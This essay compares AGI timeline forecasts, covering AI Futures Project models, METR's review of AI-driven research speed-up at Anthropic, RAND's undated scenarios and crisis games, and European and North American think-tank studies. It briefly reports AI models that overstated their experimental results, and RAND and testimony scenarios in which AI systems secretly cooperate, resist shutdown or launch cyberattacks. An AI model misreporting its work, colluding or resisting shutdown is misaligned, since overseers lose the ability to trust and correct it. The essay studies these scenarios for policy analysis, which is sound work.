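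The horizon an Automated Coder would need is still a matter of judgment. Until early 2026 Kokotajlo thought it would need an 80% horizon of three years. In April he cut this to one year, which the AI Futures Project attributed to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the 4-month doubling time he had just adopted in place of 5.5 months. His date moved by a year and a half, so roughly a third of that change came from his impression of one model. That impression may well have been right, but nobody else can check it. By August the group doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

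The model's early dates don't seem to result from its complexity. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version with eight parameters, and in February it gave a date of about 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research and development. At the time, Lifland's date for coding automation, an easier milestone, was also early 2032.

### Uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the group added two more ways of estimating when coding will be automated. Its preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles.

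Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the remainder (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. His median was earlier, November 2027, partly because the doubling time in the full model shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding.

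Forecasts based on uplift depend less on the chosen endpoint than those based on time horizons, but they depend heavily on the starting value. A METR experiment found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic employees estimated their own uplift at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives in 33 months if uplift starts at 1.2 and in 13 months if it starts at 4.

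Surveys like Anthropic's are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier one and criticised its sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions, and cited its own finding that people answer such questions inaccurately. Kokotajlo's group argued in August that a constant bias would have little effect on the doubling time. The survey answers had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and exaggeration alone could produce that rise only if employees exaggerated more each month. Kokotajlo still used a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

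Forecasters using the remaining method extrapolate the leading AI company's annual revenue to the level they guess it would reach when it had an Automated Coder. Customers pay for messy real work, so revenue avoids the worst problem with benchmarks, though it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold, so much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total.

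Kokotajlo found it striking that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. He also noted that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events continued at 75% of the speed of *AI 2027*. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs, but he picked the settings for all three methods himself. The group concedes that its members may have leaned unconsciously towards what they already believed. Lifland and Halstead got later dates using the same three methods.

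### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI is already making research much faster, forecasters have less need to guess how strong the loop will be. This is why METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved so many dates. METR's researchers saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Besides the doubling of Anthropic's pace, which they measured against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, they reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.)

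METR estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used this figure to derive a 1.7-fold speed-up, which they estimate is five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz admits that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result, but other close observers were. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

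Estimates of how much AI helps tend to be smaller when they are based on measures closer to actual progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had before AI. Staff estimated their uplift at fourfold, and Kokotajlo estimated it at twofold. Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in code implies that AI more than doubles what an individual researcher achieves. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, and each project still needs as much code and thought as before, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore means that people have found ways to substitute code for other work or are writing a lot of code of little value. Kwa favours the first explanation, but others at METR disagree with him.

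Speeding up research is also easier for AI than leading it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported on an experiment that tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method.

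This result is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic. A company could work 1.7 times as fast because AI writes the code and runs the experiments, while people still decide what to try. The failures in Epoch AI's experiment are stronger evidence against a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, because that milestone requires AI to make those decisions better than the best people do. The evidence on AI's research taste is thin and mixed. Halstead cites preliminary, unpublished results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but the research questions had checkable answers, and one would expect AI to do best on those.

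### The break in pretraining loss

The newest evidence comes from the loss figures that OpenAI published in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to them, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each further cut in loss requires more computing than the last, so a slowdown would have been less surprising.

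AI-driven research could explain the break, but so could a backlog of ordinary human research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. When the company solved its problems, it could apply two years of that research at once and use computing power that it had not been able to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar account of a model from around March 2026. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

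Two indexes that combine many benchmarks show no such break from trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a better-pretrained model may not pull ahead on benchmarks by as much as its loss would suggest. METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a note that was reviewed less than its usual reports.

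The next few models should help show which explanation is right. If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, because the two-year backlog of ideas can only be used up once, and OpenAI's figures will be of little use for forecasting 2027. If AI is speeding up AI research, the loss should keep falling steeply after the backlog is gone.

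## Why do RAND's scenarios name no year while its crisis games start within 18 months?

The RAND researchers who write about AGI and geopolitics don't forecast its arrival by extending doubling times or counting orders of magnitude. In July 2025 they published eight futures shaped by AGI and dated none of them. The futures describe what AGI might do to the balance of power, which the researchers thought they could discuss without a year. Three months later they published the results of crisis games set in the very near future. In one, AI agents attack the United States, and in another, China stakes $200 billion on reaching AGI within a year. Officials in the games have to handle an emergency with the tools they already have, so the emergency has to happen soon. Gregory Smith, a RAND policy analyst, worked on both the futures and the games, so the difference doesn't come from a disagreement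 inside RAND about when AGI will arrive.

### Eight futures without a date

Pavel and colleagues define AGI as powerful AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and they ask how it would shift power between countries. Their eight scenarios combine two axes. The first is how centralized AGI development is, since several actors might race closely or one might be well ahead. The second is the geopolitical outcome. AGI might strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries, weaken both, or never arrive because something halts its development.

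| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| AGI strengthens the United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| AGI strengthens US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| AGI weakens both | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Each scenario includes a short story and a discussion of its assumptions. In The New '90s, AI helps attackers more than defenders, so the US government takes direct control of AI development, and the country ends up about as dominant as it was after the Cold War. In Cold War 2, AGI stays so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, and China catches up with the United States. In The Wild Frontier, AGI becomes cheap, and governments have to cope with criminals and corporations that also have it. In The AGI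 Coup, companies deploy their systems in a hurry, the systems cooperate with one another, and people can no longer switch them off.

None of these scenarios names a year. The New '90s comes closest, with other countries creating AGI more than a year after the United States does and taking years longer to put it to use, but that gap could begin in 2028 or in 2048. In the last two scenarios in the table, a treaty or the threat of war stops AGI or at least delays it, so an arrival year would mean little.

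A reader can still guess when the scenarios take place. Pavel and colleagues describe a world in which the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips, and private American firms lead AI development. China is the main rival, and nearly all the experts they interviewed ranked it second in AI. These conditions might well last another five or ten years, but it would be surprising if all of them lasted twenty. So although they make no forecast, most of their scenarios fit an early AGI better than a late one.

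The year could also affect which scenario comes true. Pavel and colleagues note that if training becomes cheaper and easier, more actors will be able to build powerful AI, and the United States will find it harder to stay in control. Better algorithms do make a given level of ability cheaper over time, as Aschenbrenner's calculation assumed. Other things being equal, something like The Wild Frontier therefore looks more likely if AGI arrives in 2040 than if it arrives in 2027. The reverse could be true if the cost of the very best systems keeps rising faster than efficiency improves. Either way, the date helps determine how centralized AGI will be, but Pavel and colleagues leave it out of their discussion of that axis. They do say that countries will have very little time to adapt if AGI develops rapidly, but a rapid transition could begin next year or in twenty years.

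### Choosing scenarios by impact

The authors could leave the date out because they assumed from the start that AGI is possible and will be transformative, so they needed no evidence about its timing to ask what it might do. They were adapting assumption-based planning, a RAND method for finding the weak points in a plan by listing its assumptions.

They also chose scenarios for their impact, reasoning that even a small chance of an enormous disaster can call for a response. For example, a danger with a 50% chance of doing 10 units of damage has an expected damage of 5 units, while one with a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units has an expected damage of 10. A government that prepared only for likely events would neglect the danger with the higher expected damage.

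But the conclusion depends on the 1% figure. If the chance is actually 0.1%, the expected damage falls to 1 unit, and the ordinary danger deserves more attention. Planners therefore need a rough idea of how unlikely their scenarios are, even if they don't need to know which future is most likely. Pavel and colleagues give no such estimate. They say that the scenarios "are not meant to be predictions" and that they recommend no specific policies based on each scenario's assumptions, though they end with some broad priorities, such as keeping the American lead in AI and building alliances. The missing probabilities matter less here than they would in a spending proposal.

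In defence of their approach, they quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who complained in a 1962 foreword to a book about Pearl Harbor that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. His complaint is a good reason not to dismiss AGI because it sounds strange, but it doesn't help much in estimating how probable AGI is by a given year, since many unfamiliar things are also improbable.

RAND's wider programme on AGI takes the same approach. In June 2025, two of its leaders, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, wrote on behalf of RAND that timelines were uncertain, but that they accepted AI able to replace or surpass human abilities as a "technically credible possibility". They thought the United States should plan for AGI without knowing when or whether it would come, because dismissing the possibility would leave the country with no ideas for AGI "whenever and however it arrives, if it arrives".

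RAND's researchers nevertheless write as if time is short. Pavel and colleagues say they can't overstate how imperative it is for policymakers to begin preparing now, and RAND called the assessment of these futures an "urgent task" in its July 2025 newsletter. Preparation could be urgent because AGI might come soon, or because it might take so long that it has to start early even for a distant AGI. Pavel and colleagues mention the speed of AGI development as a reason for haste, so they seem to believe at least that it might come soon. A forecaster would want to know how probable they think that is.

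### What the experts were asked about timing

To test and revise their scenarios, Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 people, including leading AI researchers, writers on geopolitics and former policymakers. In the one question about timing on the published list, interviewers asked whether humanity was on a path to creating AGI or was unlikely to create it "in the near term".

Answers to this question couldn't have shown which year people expected AGI, because someone who expected it in 2040 could have agreed with both halves, and the list of questions doesn't define "near term". The appendix on what the experts thought important covers centralization, China, international governance and economic disruption, but not when they expected AGI.

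The interviewers also asked which of several draft futures each expert considered most likely, but the team published no count of the answers. A count would have been weak evidence, because the team had picked its experts from prominent commentators on AI and geopolitics, and the drafts differed from the eight futures it eventually published. It would at least have shown whether the experts thought any of the futures a serious prospect or all of them remote.

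Pavel and colleagues give a single figure for the timing of AGI, from a survey in which AI researchers put even odds on machines automating all human tasks by 2047. They also cite a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that AI could automate 400 to 800 million jobs by 2030. But that estimate is about automation in general, and McKinsey published it in November 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

Besides crediting Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* as earlier scenarios, RAND's researchers cite Aschenbrenner for the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up innovation across many fields, and *AI 2027* for an example of AI systems secretly cooperating. They cite Aschenbrenner's idea in the same paragraph as the survey, but do not discuss the gap between his forecast of superintelligence by about 2030 and the survey's only even odds of full automation by 2047. They neither adopt nor dispute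 the early dates. They seem to have used the forecasts for their accounts of *how* AGI could change the world, rather than for their dates.

### A question for the Senate

Mitre, who heads RAND's division for global and emerging risks, came a little closer to naming a date when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 March 2025. He asked the senators what the government would do if, "in the next few years", a leading AI lab announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drew on a paper of the same name that he and Predd had published in February.

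The rest of the testimony explains why they should care. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that destroys the enemy's ability to strike back. It might also change the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it at different speeds. Amateurs might use it to learn how to make dangerous weapons, and it might act independently and resist being turned off. Mitre also lists instability as a problem, because countries racing to build AGI might stumble into a war before any of them succeeds.

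Nine days after the hearing, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which describes a superhuman coder very similar to Mitre's hypothetical system. It arrives in March 2027, well within Mitre's "next few years". Kokotajlo's group presented this as part of its best guess about the future, while Mitre asked "what would the U.S. government do if" such a system appeared. It would therefore be unfair to call Mitre wrong if no such model exists by 2030, or to credit him with a correct forecast if one does.

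He told the senators that AGI was plausible and that the pace of its emergence was "uncertain and hotly debated". The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre that invited Predd, Mitre and two colleagues to discuss their paper, similarly described the pace in its announcement as "shrouded in a cloud of uncertainty". By June 2025 the emphasis had shifted slightly towards the near future. NSI (2025), an American research company, summarized another talk by Mitre on the five problems and concluded that AGI's "potential near-term development" called for analysis and planning, although AGI was not yet a reality. That phrase allows for near-term AGI but doesn't imply that it is more likely than distant AGI.

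In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre recommends that the government plan under this uncertainty by learning what current AI can do, experimenting with military uses, and preparing for a wide range of contingencies, including a loss of control and a surprise Chinese lead. The first two are worthwhile on almost any timeline. Contingency plans depend more on when AGI arrives, because a plan written for the computers, laws and armed forces of 2025 may be obsolete by the time anyone needs it.

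Mitre's point about instability also gives RAND a reason to follow other people's forecasts, whatever it thinks of their accuracy. He suggests that countries' beliefs about AGI's feasibility could matter as much as the technology itself. If Chinese leaders became convinced that the United States would have AGI within a year, they might do something drastic even if the real date were 2040. Similarly, in Mushroom Cloud Computing, China escalates because its leaders expect to fall permanently behind, and Pavel and colleagues stress that perceptions of AGI's value could drive the conflict more than its actual abilities.

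### The day after AGI

RAND's Infinite Potential crisis games put people in the position that Mitre asked the senators to imagine. Girven, a RAND researcher, reported in October 2025 that the team had played 52 games over the previous year, using nine scenarios. Each game lasts two hours, so his total of more than 1,400 player hours means about 13 or 14 people per game. He describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

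RAND's crisis-game format predates current AI. RAND first developed "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation. Its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later exercise that led officials and telecommunications executives through an imaginary attack on information systems. The AGI games likewise start with a crisis already under way, and participants consider what the government should do about it.

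In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) doubt that the US government will make policy in advance for most of AGI's effects, because those effects could be so large and are so hard to predict in detail. They expect policy to develop through crises and particular incidents. They thought games would be useful because a game can at least show what information, capabilities and plans officials would wish they had in such a crisis.

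The ten to sixteen players usually act as the president's senior security advisers on the National Security Council's Principals Committee. They respond to the crisis over two turns, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Nobody has to prepare, which makes it easier to recruit busy people and to repeat the same scenario with different groups.

The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months after the day of the game. Smith and colleagues say they chose this "relatively quick time frame" because AI is improving so fast that they wanted to explore what a crisis might look like in the short term. Their explanation includes no estimate of how likely a crisis is within 18 months.

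Probably just as important, the near date keeps the briefing short. Players are to assume that technology, politics and international relations are much as they are today unless the scenario specifies otherwise. A game set in 2035 would have to explain who governs China, what happened to Taiwan and how the US Army uses drones, which would take too long in a two-hour game. The players' experience would also be less useful. A former deputy secretary knows how the departments of 2025 respond to an emergency, but much of that knowledge would not apply in a world that RAND had to invent.

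RAND's designers set the crisis 12 to 18 months after the day of play, so its date moves with the calendar. A game played in April 2025 would open between April and October 2026, and the same game played in May 2026 would open between May and November 2027. A forecast date, such as Kokotajlo's 2027, stays fixed unless the forecaster changes their mind.

### An attack in early 2026

RAND played Robot Insurgency, its game about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The game is set in late 2025 or early 2026, less than a year after the first runs rather than the usual 12 to 18 months, perhaps because the designers wrote the scenario some time before they first played it. Moving the date by six months would not have changed anything the players had to decide, though an error of that size would be worth correcting in a forecast.

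The players' main problem was working out who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, players thought the attack would be an act of war and the United States would have to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help to secure networks before it spread further. Doing both at once would be very hard. The players therefore looked for no-regret responses that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They would have faced the same dilemma in a game set in 2032, although they might have had better tools for resolving it.

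Robot Insurgency is set at least a year before the superhuman coder arrives in *AI 2027*. Its designers stipulated that date rather than forecasting it, so the earlier setting doesn't show that RAND is more alarmed about AI. In the same publication, they call AGI hypothetical and note that people disagree about how to define it.

The games' start date isn't a stipulated date for AGI. Infinite Potential's scenarios cover several levels of AI ability, and the designers describe each one as both an acute crisis and a signpost on a path to transformative AI. The rogue agents are formidable, but the plot doesn't require them to match humans at every intellectual task. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that depends even less on AGI. Over ten sessions, 119 people dealt with a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus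 that escaped by accident. An AI could contribute to such a disaster while being much worse than people at most other work.

RAND's researchers presumably think the crises in their games are possible within 18 months, or they wouldn't ask former senior officials to rehearse them. But the date doesn't show how likely they think such a crisis is. Two hours of rehearsal would be worthwhile even if they put the chance of something like Robot Insurgency at 2%, given the size of the disaster, and the game would look the same if they put it at 30%.

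The players' behaviour doesn't show when to expect a crisis, because they had to accept the one in the game as real and didn't need an opinion on whether it would happen. By RAND's count, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts. One of the four sessions had a single participant from government and nine junior analysts. The results are useful evidence of what such people would want in an emergency.

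### China's twelve months

In the Two Moonshots game, described in Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), players learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

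The 12 months is the target of a fictional Chinese programme. RAND doesn't claim that China has such a programme or that it would succeed. If the game follows the usual design, the programme begins 12 to 18 months after the players meet, and its deadline falls 24 to 30 months after they meet. For a game played in mid-2025, the deadline would fall between mid-2027 and the end of that year. The overlap with *AI 2027* results from adding two stipulated intervals to the date of play, so a game played a year later would have a deadline in 2028.

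RAND ran Two Moonshots six times. The players had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and whether the American company really had AGI. They also argued about how much it would matter if China reached AGI first. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI wanted to slow China's progress or accelerate America's. Others worried more about safety, and some of the steps they favoured would have given up part of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act quickly and bypass the government's normal procedures.

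Many of these disagreements rested on a judgment about how much time was left. The players wanted the government to be able to check technical claims about frontier AI, at home and abroad, and to work out quickly what a claimed breakthrough would mean. METR and the AI-safety forecasters try to do much of this. RAND avoids giving its own date for AGI, but its players repeatedly found that they needed someone to assess other people's dates.

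### Still hypothetical in November 2026

The newest of these publications, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), appeared after forecasters had moved their expected AGI dates much earlier. It brings together 26 games about economic disruption that people from government, business and civil society played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, and the findings suggest that existing safety nets might not cope.

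If these games used the standard setting, their crises would have begun at various times from April 2026 to November 2027. Combining the 26 games is still reasonable in a study of how people respond to a crisis, although it would be odd to combine forecasts spread over those 19 months, since they would be predictions of different things. The more serious worry is that AI changed a good deal between the first game and the last, so players in May 2026 may have found the same story more believable than players in April 2025 did.

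The findings came out on 16 November 2026, six days after Lifland and colleagues judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. RAND nevertheless opens its summary by writing that AGI "remains hypothetical", the same phrase Smith and colleagues had used in October 2025. Between the two publications, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had probably moved up from around 2030 to 2027.

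RAND could hardly have rewritten a reviewed publication in six days, and the games it covers had ended in May. In April, though, the forecasts had already begun to shift toward earlier arrival dates. It isn't clear that a faster review would have changed the wording, because "hypothetical" accurately describes AGI until someone builds it, whether that is thirty years away or a month.

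## Which security studies give a range of years, and on what evidence?

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a joint study by RAND's European arm and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, concluded that "a plausible window for AGI emergence falls between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier". It appeared five months after RAND's American researchers published their eight undated futures. The study makes a much fuller case for its dates than other security writers do for theirs. They tend to give a shorter horizon on less evidence, or to leave the question open.

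Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference in 2025 that officials once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. Negele and colleagues wanted to assess whether such claims were credible and how Europe should respond if they were.

The researchers define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Between July and November 2025, they reviewed about 300 publications on AGI's timing, its effect on geopolitics and Europe's readiness. For the timing, they gathered other people's forecasts, then looked for anything that might stop AI progress before AGI. They didn't build a forecasting model or run a survey.

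### The forecasts behind the window

Many of the forecasts come from a 2025 review by Benjamin Todd, which covers company leaders, AI researchers, the forecasting platform Metaculus, the small forecasting group Samotsvety, and a 2022 survey of "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Negele and colleagues add a 2023 review by Epoch AI, which averaged forecasts of transformative AI from explicit models and from the judgment of individuals and groups.

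| Source of forecast | When made | Estimate for AGI or transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | 2024–2025 | Within roughly 2 to 5 years |
| Metaculus | Late 2024 | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 |
| Samotsvety | By 2023 | About 25% by the late 2020s |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | About 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by the 2040s |
| Epoch AI's average of judgments | 2023 | 25% by 2030, 57% by 2050 |
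| Epoch AI's average of models | 2023 | 8% by 2030, 27% by 2050 |

The superforecasters' medians were substantially later than those of Metaculus or Samotsvety, but they gave them before some of the latest progress in AI.

Negele and colleagues see problems with several of these groups. Company leaders know what their next models can do, but they also have reasons to sound optimistic. Todd thinks their forecasts are probably too early by several years rather than decades. AI researchers have repeatedly underestimated near-term progress, and their survey answers contradict one another. The Metaculus forecast uses a demanding definition of AGI that includes robotics, yet its median, which was about 50 years away in 2020, has moved up to 2031.

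Epoch AI's models give later dates partly because some of them use little evidence about current AI. One estimates how much computing power AGI would need by analogy with the human brain and with evolution, and its median arrival date is around the 2050s. Others model the development of AGI as a series of attempts that may succeed or fail, and their median dates are usually after 2050.

Todd's and Epoch AI's reviews also overlap. Both include Metaculus and Samotsvety, and both use surveys of AI researchers, though from different years. Negele and colleagues note that Epoch AI's average of judgments is broadly consistent with Todd's review, but two summaries of much the same forecasters were unlikely to differ much.

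The forecasts were also old when the study came out. The Metaculus figure was about a year old, and most of the others were at least two. The authors acknowledge that Epoch AI's review doesn't account for progress after 2023. The forecasts' age matters because nearly every group that had updated its forecast had moved it earlier.

### What might stop AI before AGI?

Negele and colleagues next consider whether AI developers might run out of data, computing power, electricity or ideas.

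Data looked like the nearest limit on AI progress because, by late 2024, developers were already training models on most of the good text on the internet. They have since turned to reinforcement learning, which produces new training material without new human writing, but the skills it teaches may not transfer to other tasks. For example, an AI that has learned to file American tax returns might struggle with European ones. The paper concludes that a shortage of data could slow progress, but that there is no strong reason to expect it to stop progress.

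It is harder to keep increasing computing power. The amount developers use to train the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year. The study cites a projection that AI data centres will need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity. Companies were reviving nuclear plants and buying power stations abroad to ship to the United States. Each expansion also takes longer than the last. Going from 1,000 chips to 10,000 may require only more servers, but going from 100,000 to a million may require new power plants, and investors might want to see a profit before paying for them.

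The authors therefore think growth in computing may slow somewhat, but they still expect large increases before 2030. They cite experts who were confident that a training run would by then use about 1,000 times as much computing as the largest model of 2025, which is roughly the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-5.

Better algorithms are the least predictable factor. The computing needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Together with the growth in computing power, this made effective compute grow about 15-fold a year. Negele and colleagues start from this faster growth, compared with about tenfold a year in Aschenbrenner's trend, but still name a later date than he did. Unlike him, they don't assume that a further jump of known size in computing will produce an automated researcher.

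The paper also considers whether AI will speed up AI research. One theoretical study it cites gives a 40% chance that automation could compress three years of progress into four months. Eight leading researchers disagreed in interviews about how large the speed-up would be, but generally agreed that AI could in theory take over the core engineering. The paper concludes that algorithms could push progress well above the trend, and it finds no clear reason to expect a slowdown before AGI.

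This part of the study rules out any obvious obstacle to AI progress before 2030, which is a narrower finding than its place in the argument suggests. It means that AI can keep improving, but it doesn't show how far away AGI is, so the choice of a decade still depends on the forecasts.

### How they arrive at 2030 to 2040

Negele and colleagues review the evidence and judge, without calculating a range, that AGI "could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040", with a "non-trivial chance" of an earlier arrival. Todd had concluded that people should take a horizon of 3 to 15 years seriously, which in 2025 meant 2028 to 2040. Negele and colleagues' range also ends in 2040 but starts two years later, and they don't explain why.

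The averages these studies cite also don't single out the 2030s. Epoch AI's average of judgments gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a further 32% chance between 2030 and 2050. If that 32% were spread evenly, about 16% would fall in the 2030s, less than the chance of arrival before then. Epoch AI's average of models gives about a 10% chance of AGI in the 2030s and an over 80% chance that it comes after 2040 or never.

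The window is therefore not a confidence interval. The paper does "not claim that AGI is likely or inevitable on any particular timeline". It claims only that near-term AGI is plausible enough for European policymakers to take seriously, and it acknowledges the argument that AGI may need several fundamental breakthroughs that take much longer. This claim would be very hard to disprove. AGI in 2028 would fit the words "or potentially earlier", and if AGI hadn't arrived by 2041, that wouldn't contradict the paper either, because it never called AGI likely by then.

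One of their more specific forecasts is already out of date. Using METR's finding that AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, they wrote that by 2031 AI would succeed half the time at month-long software tasks, which might be enough to automate much of AI research. That date was cautious even when they wrote it. GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was 6.2 doublings short of a working month (about 167 hours), and at seven months per doubling, AI would reach a month in early 2029. In November 2026, METR measured a horizon of a working week, which is two doublings short of a month. At the latest pace, AI would reach a month around the middle of 2027.

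When Negele and colleagues published their study on 16 December 2025, its range of years was close to what prominent AI-safety forecasters believed. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's January 2026 medians for AGI both fell inside it. Most of the gap opened during 2026, as the forecasters moved their dates earlier, starting in April. Negele and colleagues reissued the study in May without changing its content. A report that takes months to review and print will often lag behind forecasters who update every quarter, and in 2026 that lag led to a difference of several years.

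### Five years, one year or no judgment

Cass-Beggs and da Mota give a shorter horizon. They wrote their report for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank that ran the March 2025 workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. They say governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including the possibility of AGI or superintelligence "being developed in the coming five years". In their conclusion, they put the time left at "possibly as little as 1–2 years".

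The report also uses an assumed date, 2030, as the end point for the five AI paths its workshop considered. On the slowest path, AI barely improves. On the next two, it improves but doesn't reach human level in every area. On the fourth it reaches AGI, and on the fifth superintelligence. In a footnote, Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that they chose 2030 for the sake of the exercise and could have used 2027 or 2035, which would only have changed how likely each level of ability was. They call the slowest path unlikely but give no other odds, so having two of the five paths reach AGI by 2030 doesn't imply a 40% chance.

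They support the five-year horizon with Metaculus forecasts, METR's time horizons, statements by company leaders and a collection of expert predictions by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. They warn that companies may exaggerate, but add that whistleblowers and independent observers find similar dates plausible. Their case doesn't need strong evidence, because they argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. An official who thinks the company leaders are badly wrong could accept that argument unless she thinks the chance is close to zero.

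The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American group concerned with technological competition with China, gave an even earlier date. Its January 2025 memo to the incoming president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, stated that "the next level of AGI is expected to be here this year" and urged the United States to launch several programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

The memo supports its date with two references and offers no survey, benchmark or model. One reference is a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had a commercial interest in people believing that AGI was near. The other is an article in *Foreign Policy* by Ylli Bajraktari, a colleague who also writes for SCSP and co-wrote its paper on the trends leading to AGI, *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues, 2024).

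It's also unclear what SCSP expected to arrive in 2025. In its memo, SCSP uses a scheme of AGI levels and acknowledges that the "virtuoso" levels were not here yet, but it doesn't specify which level would come that year, so nobody can check whether the prediction came true. Someone who read only the sentence about "this year" might reasonably have expected a much bigger event than SCSP predicted.

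*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, does not predict when AGI will arrive. Its introduction mentions forecasts that AGI could emerge "in the near to medium term", and attributes them to AI's steady progress, but CNAS declines to judge "whether or when AGI will emerge". The paper instead "stipulates a world where AGI is imminent or already exists". It examines the choices the United States and China would face in four successive but undated phases, from the period when both are pursuing AGI to the period when both have it.

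CNAS published this in late August 2026, when AI-safety forecasters had been moving their dates earlier for months. It had reason to be cautious, since CNAS had argued in a commentary the previous December that "no one knows whether AGI is possible" (CNAS, 2025). The stipulation works well enough for an account of how AGI might change the balance of power, but it doesn't help a defence ministry decide whether to prepare this year or in ten years.

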